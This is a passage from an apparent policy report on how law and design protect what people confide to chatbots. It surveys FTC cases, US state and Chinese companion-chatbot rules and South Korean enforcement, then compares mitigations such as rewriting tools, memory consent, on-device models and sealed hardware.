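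The Fair Credit Reporting Act might apply if a chatbot company regularly sold facts about users' debts to lenders or landlords, who then used them to decide on loans or tenancies. It would not normally apply if the company used the same facts to choose an ad.

### What the FTC can do

The FTC can act against almost any company for deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

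In 2023, the FTC brought a case against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, over health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. GoodRx had promised not to share health information with advertisers. According to the FTC, it sent details of users' medications and conditions to companies including Facebook and Google, and uploaded the contact details of people who had bought particular drugs so that it could show them related ads on Facebook. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising.

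BetterHelp, an online counselling service, told people that their answers to its intake questionnaire would stay private between them and their counsellor. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook, Snapchat and others information about its users, including their email addresses. An email address is not usually health information, but these identified people seeking therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which went to refunds, and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

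Both companies shared data with outsiders after promising not to, so the cases are a weaker precedent against a company that uses conversations in its own advertising system and describes this in its policy. But the FTC also called the sharing unfair because the companies did not get users' express consent, and it could try that argument against a chatbot company that made no false promise.

A chatbot's own words, such as the assurances of privacy from Character.AI's "therapists", might count as a promise. The test for deception depends on the impression a reasonable consumer gets, so these statements could matter there even if they do not under bankruptcy law. The company would probably reply that it labels its characters as fiction.

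The FTC can also seek the deletion of AI models. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. A chatbot company that trained on chats it had promised to exclude could also face a demand to delete the resulting models.

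The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It was able to fine GoodRx under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain companies outside HIPAA to tell people about unauthorised disclosures of their health records. The rule covers electronic health records that can draw on several sources, a description that fits ChatGPT's feature for connecting medical records and Apple Health much better than it fits an ordinary chat.

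In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the FTC's announcement, the commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders, which cover, among other things, how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond.

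These orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. Its similar study of social media and video streaming companies took almost four years.

### State laws on sensitive data

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. The act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, applies to information about a consumer's physical or mental health, including facts a company infers from other data. A business needs consent to collect this information for any purpose beyond providing what the consumer asked for. The act defines "collect" to include processing, so it also limits how a business uses the information. To sell the information, a business needs the consumer's signed authorisation, which expires after a year.

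If the woman lived in Seattle, a chatbot company could use her diagnosis to answer her, but would probably need her consent to train a model on it or use it to choose ads. This law would not cover her rent arrears. She could sue under the state's consumer protection act only if she had suffered an injury to her business or property, and distress alone would not be enough.

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers more kinds of information but generally requires adults to act first. Californians can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive personal information, which includes health, sex life, sexual orientation and bank account login details, but not ordinary debts. After such a request, a company can still show non-personalised ads based on the current conversation. The request should stop the company from using a saved diagnosis to choose later ads, though the right has an exception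 for information that a company doesn't use to infer anything about the person.

Californians can also refuse "cross-context behavioral advertising", which means ads based on what they did with other businesses or separately branded services. This definition doesn't cover ads in ChatGPT based on a user's conversations there. It might cover Instagram ads based on Meta AI conversations, because the two services have different brands.

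### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions protect users' safety but do little to protect their data. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises both. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are talking to an AI and to refer people at risk of suicide to crisis services. SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and extra safeguards for minors, such as regular breaks. According to the California Legislature's text of the law, SB 243 also keeps users' personal information out of the reports that operators must send to the state. However, an operator could comply with both laws and still train on every conversation.

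MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* describes New York's definition of an AI companion as a service that keeps information from earlier sessions to personalise its replies, asks emotional questions without prompting, and sustains a conversation about personal matters. Researchers have tested both memory and personal questions for their effect on disclosure. The law requires safety measures for services that meet the definition, but it doesn't restrict either feature.

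Many other states have followed. By June 2026, 11 had passed laws on consumer chatbots, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). In late August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 bills in 34 states. Some bills would ban selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising, and a smaller group would restrict training on minors' data, according to *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). The laws that Orrick describes mostly require notices and safety measures. One of them, in Tennessee, bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, which should at least remove one false reason for users to expect a therapist's confidentiality.

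Utah has stricter limits for a narrow group of services. Its 2025 law, HB 452, covers chatbots that offer what a reasonable person would take for mental health therapy. With limited exceptions, suppliers of these chatbots can't sell or share users' identifiable health information or what users type. They also can't use what users type to choose ads for other products, even during the same conversation. The law protects adults as well as children, but it probably doesn't protect people who confide in a general assistant, even if the conversation resembles therapy.

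Some plaintiffs have sued under much older wiretapping laws. Baker Botts (2026) points out that a company could give every notice SB 243 requires and still face a class action for recording conversations without valid consent. These lawsuits make the most sense when an outside firm records a chat on, say, a shop's website. They fit ChatGPT less well because its users knowingly send their messages to OpenAI.

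### California's new law for children

Among the state laws of 2026, California's SB 1119 has the clearest limits on the use of conversations, but it protects only people under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The year before, he had vetoed a bill that EPIC, a privacy group, described as more substantial than SB 243. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119.

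The main duties under SB 1119 start on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator of a companion chatbot may not sell a child's personal information or target ads using what the child reveals in a chat. It may use the information only to provide the service, protect users or comply with the law. The law doesn't mention model training, but this rule seems to forbid training on the information unless the operator can show that this is necessary to provide or maintain the service the child requested.

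Contextual ads remain legal within limits. If a 15-year-old says she wants running shoes, the chatbot can show her an ad for some. But the company can't add her interest in running to a profile or use her remark that she runs to avoid thinking about her parents' divorce.

SB 1119 also restricts features that might encourage disclosure. Memory is off by default, and only a parent can turn it on, with some exceptions for safety and preferences. The default time limits are one hour per session and two hours per day. Operators must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, simulating romance, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. National Law Review reports that Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly treats excessive praise of minors as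 manipulative.

Neither description includes a general limit on personal questions, although in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, asking such questions had a clearer effect on how much people disclosed than warmth did. A cold chatbot that questioned a teenager about her family could comply with most of SB 1119's rules on behaviour. The limits on what the company does with her answers therefore matter at least as much as the limits on flattery.

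Some of the safety duties also work against privacy. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has notified a parent or knows that the child died or was seriously harmed after them. These duties could save lives, but teenagers who expect their parents to find out may say less.

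Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm from the chatbot's behaviour, including unlawful ads during a chat, but not over the sale of the child's conversations.

Companies must either determine users' ages, normally using information from the operating system or app store, or give everyone the children's protections. A company that gave everyone these protections would have to stop using adults' chats in these ways too. Most companies will presumably determine ages instead, so only the general privacy law would protect the woman in the example.

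The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act already requires services that are aimed at young children, or that know a user is under 13, to get parents' consent before collecting a child's personal information. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* reports that an updated rule now requires parents' opt-in consent for targeted advertising and tightens the limits on retaining and sharing data. When it issued the rule, the FTC also said that disclosing a child's data to others for AI training requires separate parental consent.

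### Congress and the attempt to override the states

By late August 2026, the House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, according to Gluck and Fryc. None of the three had become law.

A bill by Representative Valerie Foushee would cover adults' conversations too. The July 2026 draft published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) would ban companies from selling chat logs and, in most cases, from keeping them for more than five years. It would also stop companies from charging people more, or giving them worse service, for refusing to let their chats be used to train models. The five-year limit would matter most to companies such as OpenAI that set no limit on how long they keep ordinary chats.

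The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Baker Botts reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah legislators calling the state's AI Transparency Act "unfixable". The companies' main argument for a single national standard is that dozens of different definitions and deadlines are expensive to follow. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not yet offered users anything in exchange for those laws.

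An executive order can't cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order also exempted child safety protections from its proposed federal legislation to override state laws, so laws such as SB 1119 are safer from this effort than a general limit on training or advertising would be.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

China has gone further than the American states in regulating what companion services do with adults' conversations. Five government agencies issued interim measures on "human-like interaction services" on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the full text into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises it in English.

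Under Article 16, a provider needs a user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in conversations, unless another law provides otherwise. Separate consent means agreement to that particular use, so accepting the general terms of service is not enough. Providers also need explicit consent or a legal basis to share conversations with third parties, and they must let users copy and delete their chat histories.

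The stricter draft would have required separate consent to train on any conversation with a user, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered the most burdensome of its operating requirements. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on user data by default and let people opt out. The final text lets companies keep doing this for ordinary remarks, but they must either separate out the sensitive ones or ask for consent to use everything.

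China's general privacy law defines sensitive information as data whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property, such as medical information and financial accounts. The definition is more flexible than Europe's fixed list, and it might cover a user's rent arrears or sexual orientation. But a company would have to apply it to millions of messages, and could easily miss a sensitive fact in an ordinary complaint about work.

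Article 8 bars providers from generating content that induces people to reveal private or personal information, or extracts it from them. This covers the chatbot's questions, which American companion laws mostly don't regulate. It probably doesn't forbid every follow-up question, since a service that couldn't ask what was wrong would offer little emotional support. The same article bans excessive efforts to please users that make them emotionally dependent and damage their real relationships. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) discusses the wider privacy and dependence risks behind the rules.

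The measures cover services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering services that don't do this. As in Utah, someone who confides in a general-purpose assistant may therefore not get the extra protection, though the general privacy law still applies.

Providers must also watch for users who clearly show signs of suicide or face a major financial loss, and must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. That contact could be someone the user has been hiding the problem from, such as a husband who doesn't know about her debts.

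Fines under the measures run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), which is little to a large company. But these fines apply only where other laws set no penalty, and the general privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

### South Korea's cases

In 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) over Lee Luda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab had collected private messages through apps such as Science of Love, which analysed couples' conversations for signs of affection. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop the chatbot. The apps' terms mentioned developing new services, but the commission held that users could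 not have expected this chatbot.

Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million real sentences written by women in their twenties, so it could repeat someone's words without having memorised them in training. People reported that it produced names and addresses. The messages also contained the words of partners who may never have used the apps and had no chance to refuse.

In a much smaller case in 2023, the commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report promptly that the March 2023 fault had exposed the details of 687 South Korean users.

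In February 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, suspended new downloads of its chatbot in South Korea after the commission raised concerns. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and recommended deleting the prompts. DeepSeek added a way for users to refuse to have their prompts used for training, and the app returned to South Korean stores in April. The suspension probably put more pressure on DeepSeek than a fine like OpenAI's would have.

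South Korea's privacy law requires separate consent, or specific legal permission, to process information about health or sex life. Information about debt gets only the ordinary protection for personal data. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds a duty to tell people when they are using generative AI but has no special rule for intimate conversations.

### The rules compared

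| Rule | Who must comply | Health data | Financial data | Intimate data | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Health insurers, most health providers and their contractors | Authorisation for sale and most marketing | Protected in patient and billing records | Protected in patient records | US health department |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Financial businesses | No specific rule | Notice, security and a right to refuse some sharing | No specific rule | FTC and financial regulators |
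| FTC Act | Most companies | No deceptive or unfair use | No deceptive or unfair use | No deceptive or unfair use | FTC |
| My Health My Data Act (Washington) | Businesses that handle consumers' health data | Consent for uses beyond the service; signed authorisation for sale | None | Sexual and reproductive health only | State attorney general; consumers |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger businesses and some that trade in data | Right to limit some uses | Right to limit some uses of account logins, but not debts | Right to limit some uses of data on sex life and orientation | State attorney general and privacy agency |
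| SB 243 (California) and New York's companion law | Companion chatbot operators | Crisis measures; no general data limits | None | Notices; no general data limits | Injured users in California; attorney general in New York |
| HB 452 (Utah) | Mental health chatbot suppliers | Almost no sale or sharing; no ads for other products based on chats | Same limits for anything typed | Same limits for anything typed | State consumer protection division |
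| SB 1119 (California), from July 2027 | Companion chatbot operators that allow under-18s | No sale or ads based on personal disclosures; other uses limited | Same limits | Same limits, and no simulated romance | Public prosecutors; families for some violations |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Services aimed at under-13s, or that know they have them | Parental consent | Parental consent | Parental consent | FTC and state attorneys general |
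| China's interim measures | Services offering continuing emotional interaction | Separate consent for training | Separate consent for training if sensitive | Separate consent for training if sensitive | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| South Korea's privacy law | Organisations that handle personal data | Separate consent or specific legal permission | Consent or another legal basis | Separate consent or specific legal permission for data on sex life | Personal Information Protection Commission |

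## Ways to reduce exposure without losing the benefits

Users can most reliably keep a secret from a chatbot company by not typing it. But if the woman with bipolar disorder had kept quiet, she would have told nobody that she had stopped her medication. A comparison of protections should therefore start with what she would lose by staying silent.

### What people gain by confiding

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91.7% of those in the RAND survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful. Only a quarter called it very helpful, and the researchers caution that some may have rated the advice as helpful because it flattered them.

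Trials give better evidence. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled studies of adolescents and young adults. Across six of them, stress fell by 0.41 standard deviations more among chatbot users than in the comparison groups. If the results follow a normal curve, the average chatbot user improved more than about 66% of the comparison group. But these trials compare using a chatbot with not using one, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from confiding.

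*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes two studies in which people in a bad mood gained more from disclosing to a robot than from writing in a journal or on social media. Some of the relief therefore seems to depend on getting an answer. This fits the 2018 finding by Ho and colleagues that talking about feelings helped people even when they thought their partner was a chatbot.

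Some people also tell chatbots what they find hard to tell a clinician. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a person with a mental health disorder gave sexual anxiety as an example. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) surveyed users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, and found that those who had been in therapy rated it more helpful if shame was a barrier for them. But their therapists may not hear these disclosures. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 35 of 42 psychology students who had used both chatbots and therapy had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

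An experiment by Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, suggests the opposite. They asked 373 people to imagine a consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor by text could be due to chance, and many people in the doctor-by-text group thought they were dealing with a machine. Answers about an imagined consultation are also weak evidence of what people do at home.

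*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one. Only those who had wanted the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But everyone who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily personal conversations with AI shifted preferences from humans towards AI. The relief that the woman gets from a chatbot could therefore make her less likely to tell her wife.

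Heavy disclosure may not help either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that companionship use was associated with lower well-being among people who disclosed a lot, although unhappy people may have more to disclose. On balance, confiding in a chatbot seems to bring modest relief, mostly to people who want to do it and find it hard to tell anyone else, so a protection that scared them away would do some harm.

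### Warnings and rewriting tools

The best time to warn users is just before they send a message. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (March 2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo built a copy of ChatGPT with a privacy panel. When a user pressed send, software checked the message for names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. If it found any, it held the message and listed them. The user could replace each one with a label, a fake value or, in some cases, something vaguer, or could send the message unchanged.

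Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts. The researchers had planted personal details in the material. Without the panel, eight of the students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. A companion paper, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), reports that, of nine students using the panel, three masked everything it flagged, five masked some of it, and one masked nothing. At least a week later, all ten could describe ways of masking details, compared with three before the study.

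Everyone used the panel in their second session, so practice may explain part of the change. Two students found the repeated interruptions tedious. Four noticed or suspected that the panel had missed something, such as a bank account number, and did nothing about it, perhaps because they had come to rely on the software.

The panel would also have let the woman's message through without a warning, because she typed no name or number. Masking identifiers is useful for contracts and emails, but it does little to protect a confession like hers, since the company can already identify her from her account.

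A tool that understands the request can do more. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes such a tool. In its strictest mode, it removes each personal detail if possible, otherwise replaces it with the most general wording that works, and keeps it only if both fail. If the woman wanted a letter to her landlord, the tool would delete the diagnosis and the mention of her wife but keep the two months' rent. If she asked about stopping her medication, it would keep the diagnosis, because safe advice depends on it.

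When rewriting a medical question, the rewriter in *Need to Know* (2026) kept the mention of the user's schizophrenia and dropped incidental details. But 7.2% of all the rewrites in the study added a sensitive detail that was not in the question. One added a pet Chihuahua, but an invented symptom would be more dangerous.

People can reduce what they reveal by rewriting their messages before sending them. In *Beyond PII* (2025), 240 Americans rewrote text to stop a model from inferring personal facts. They only partly succeeded, and ChatGPT's rewrites worked better. But asking ChatGPT to hide a fact means telling it the fact first, so the rewriter needs to run on the user's device. In 2025 Jijie Zhou and colleagues tested Rescriber, a browser extension that can rewrite messages this way. The 12 participants rated a version with a small model about as highly as one that used GPT-4o.

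Users can also speak as someone else. In *Alter egos alter engagement*, people who talked to a well-being chatbot from another person's perspective wrote more and in more depth, and seemed to benefit no less. A stranger reading the chat couldn't be sure whose troubles it described, but a memory feature might still record them as the user's.

### Temporary chats and consent to memory

A temporary chat in ChatGPT keeps the message out of memory, training and advertising, but the message is still logged. One drawback is that the next conversation starts with no context. Another, which Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?*, is that users have to choose the mode before they start. Some respondents to their survey had disclosed more than they meant to while distressed, drunk or short of sleep.

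Xu and colleagues collected 179 cases in which people wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted them into 15 categories. Several, such as emotional vulnerability, poor self-image and conflict with other people, are missing from both European law's special categories and the topics Anthropic names for Claude. The researchers then built FENCE, a filter that lets users select which categories to keep out of memory. All 15 are selected by default. When a small local model detects a selected category, FENCE excludes the whole conversation from memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user chooses to keep it.

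Fifteen people tried FENCE and a conventional memory system. With the conventional system, only three found the memory settings without help, and seven just asked the chatbot to forget. Twelve found it easier to understand what FENCE would remember, and ten trusted it more, but FENCE did not significantly reduce the mental effort of managing memory. Participants also disliked losing a long conversation from memory because of one sensitive remark. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, the local model found 82% of the categories that human raters had marked, and about a third of its flags were wrong.

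FENCE sends each message to Google's Gemini for a reply, but by design it does not cover what a provider does with its own copy, which leaves a large gap. Consent to memory keeps the woman's diagnosis from resurfacing when she plans a holiday with her wife, but a reviewer or a court could still see it.

Users may lose little by going without memory. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people's sense that the chatbot was competent and useful depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Someone who has to explain a chronic illness afresh every week would probably miss memory more. Switching memory off may also limit what a model infers about the user. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a small pilot with 30 sessions per person, in which memory was switched on and off in blocks of five sessions. For every participant, the number of personal attributes, out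 of eight, that a model inferred correctly first rose while memory was on.

### Models on the device and sealed hardware

If the whole model runs on the woman's laptop, her message never reaches a company. Other people could then see it only through the laptop itself, as police might in a search or a wife might if she knows the password. A model that fits on a laptop can sort messages into categories fairly well, but it is more likely than the best models to give poor advice about lithium.

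Sealed hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, is an attempt to get the privacy of a laptop with the quality of a large model. It works in steps:

- the user's device asks the server for an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running;
- the device checks that the fingerprint matches software that outside experts can inspect;
- if it does, the device encrypts the message with a key that works only inside the sealed part of the chip;
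- the chip decrypts the message, runs the model and returns an encrypted reply.

A chatbot can run on a system that prevents the operator's staff from reading messages at any point. If the software also stores nothing, there are no messages for a court or a buyer of the company to obtain. Apple introduced a system of this kind in 2024. A benchmark published that year by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that such protection slowed most queries by less than 7% on an Nvidia chip.

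Sealing conversations inside secure hardware does not fully protect them. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that can extract secret keys from several makers' chips, using physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. This would be much harder than reading an ordinary log, but the operator has the physical access it requires. Sealing conversations also gives up the safety benefits of human review.

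### Changing how the chatbot behaves

The people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep chatbots' empathy but control it. They suggested a setting for how much empathy a chatbot shows, a way to stop it from raising painful subjects, passwords for private conversations, and automatic deletion of chats after some months. One wanted an independent body to confirm that deleted chats were gone. Most had taken no steps to protect themselves.

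Users might lose little if conversational AI were less warm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions had no better emotional or social health after a month than those who had talked to the cold ones. Reducing warmth might also do little to reduce exposure, since warmth has an uncertain effect on how much people disclose.

Limiting the questions a chatbot asks has better support, because the chatbots that asked for personal information in an experiment by Zhan and colleagues got much more of it. Cao and colleagues propose that a chatbot should not probe when someone only wants to be heard. They also propose that if it needs a fact to give advice, it should explain why and accept a refusal. They have not tested this, but it seems feasible with current models. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*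 found that three models validated the user's feelings in nearly every reply. Claude invited the user to explore further in about two-thirds of its replies, but Gemini did so in fewer than a tenth, so a model can be sympathetic without asking for more.

A ban on all unprompted questions would go too far. When someone mentions that she has stopped taking a drug for bipolar disorder, for example, a good adviser asks when she stopped and whether she is safe.

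### Whether a kind reminder could backfire

Many users would learn something from a reminder of who can read the chat. Before their conversations, participants in the study by Shi and colleagues expected an AI to keep their secrets slightly better than a human would. But if a chatbot says, "I care about your privacy, so please remember that our staff may read this," the content should raise the woman's estimate of p₂, the chance that the information reaches someone else, while the considerate tone could lower it.

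No published experiment appears to have compared a warm reminder with a neutral one. The closest is a study by Cox and colleagues, in which the "stranger" that promised to forget made people more comfortable with painful questions but had no statistically significant effect on how much they wrote. The promise also came with a different character, and it reassured people, whereas a reminder would warn them.

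Privacy controls may increase exposure. In 2013 Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found that people who had more control over the publication of their information disclosed more of it, even when strangers were more likely to see it. Similarly, one of the ten students with the privacy panel stopped masking anything after he switched off memory and training. But older survey research found that elaborate promises of confidentiality can make people wary, so privacy controls could either increase or reduce disclosure.

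Until someone tests it, the safer design is probably a plain notice outside the conversation, in the company's voice rather than the chatbot's. The notice should also tell users what they can do. A participant in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), which studied risk estimates for online posts, predicted that a warning alone would leave the writer "stuck and frustrated" about what to remove.

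### Duties for companies or choices for users

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in the 2010s that the law treat companies that hold intimate data as "information fiduciaries". Fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, must act in the interests of the people who depend on them. Under his proposal, these companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Senator Brian Schatz has introduced a similar bill, the Data Care Act, several times since 2018, but Congress has not passed it.

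The idea fits chatbots better than the social networks that prompted it, because people ask chatbots for the kind of advice that doctors and lawyers give. A duty of loyalty could stop a company from using the woman's rent arrears to sell her a ruinous loan, whatever her settings. It would also impose some of the duties that the proposed "AI privilege" lacks.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a business built on targeted advertising can't serve both them and its users. The law could put users first, but "loyalty" would still be vague. A duty of loyalty might forbid training on intimate chats, or permit it because better models help users. Detailed rules, such as a ban on reusing health disclosures for ads, are easier to enforce.

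The argument for letting users choose is that they want different things. One participant in the FENCE study kept his professional background in memory so he wouldn't have to explain it again, while another saw emotional disclosures as diary entries that the AI should never bring up. But having a choice protects only the people who use it, and few participants in these studies did so without prompting.

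A cautious default that users can relax works reasonably well for what a chatbot remembers and how it talks to them, because they can see both. A duty on the company makes more sense when their data goes into a training run, an ad auction or a bankruptcy sale, which they can't see.

The table applies the measures to the woman's message as she typed it. "Open" means the message can still reach that destination. A warning or reminder would change the result only if she edited the message or didn't send it.

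| Measure | Log | Memory | Reviewers | Training | Ads | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names and numbers | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Rewriting on her device, for the landlord letter | Rent only | Rent only | Rent only | Rent only | Rent only | Rent only |
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Closed | Open for safety and legal reasons | Closed | Closed | Open while the log exists |
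| Consent before memory | Open | Closed unless she agrees | Open | Open | Closed only for ads based on memory | Open |
| Model on her device | Her device only | Her device only | Closed | Closed | Closed | Anyone who gets into the device |
| Sealed hardware that stores nothing | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed unless someone breaks the seal |
| Less empathy or fewer questions | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
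| Fiduciary duty | Open, with a duty of care | Only in her interests | Limited | Depends on the wording | Closed to harmful uses | Sale limited; courts open |
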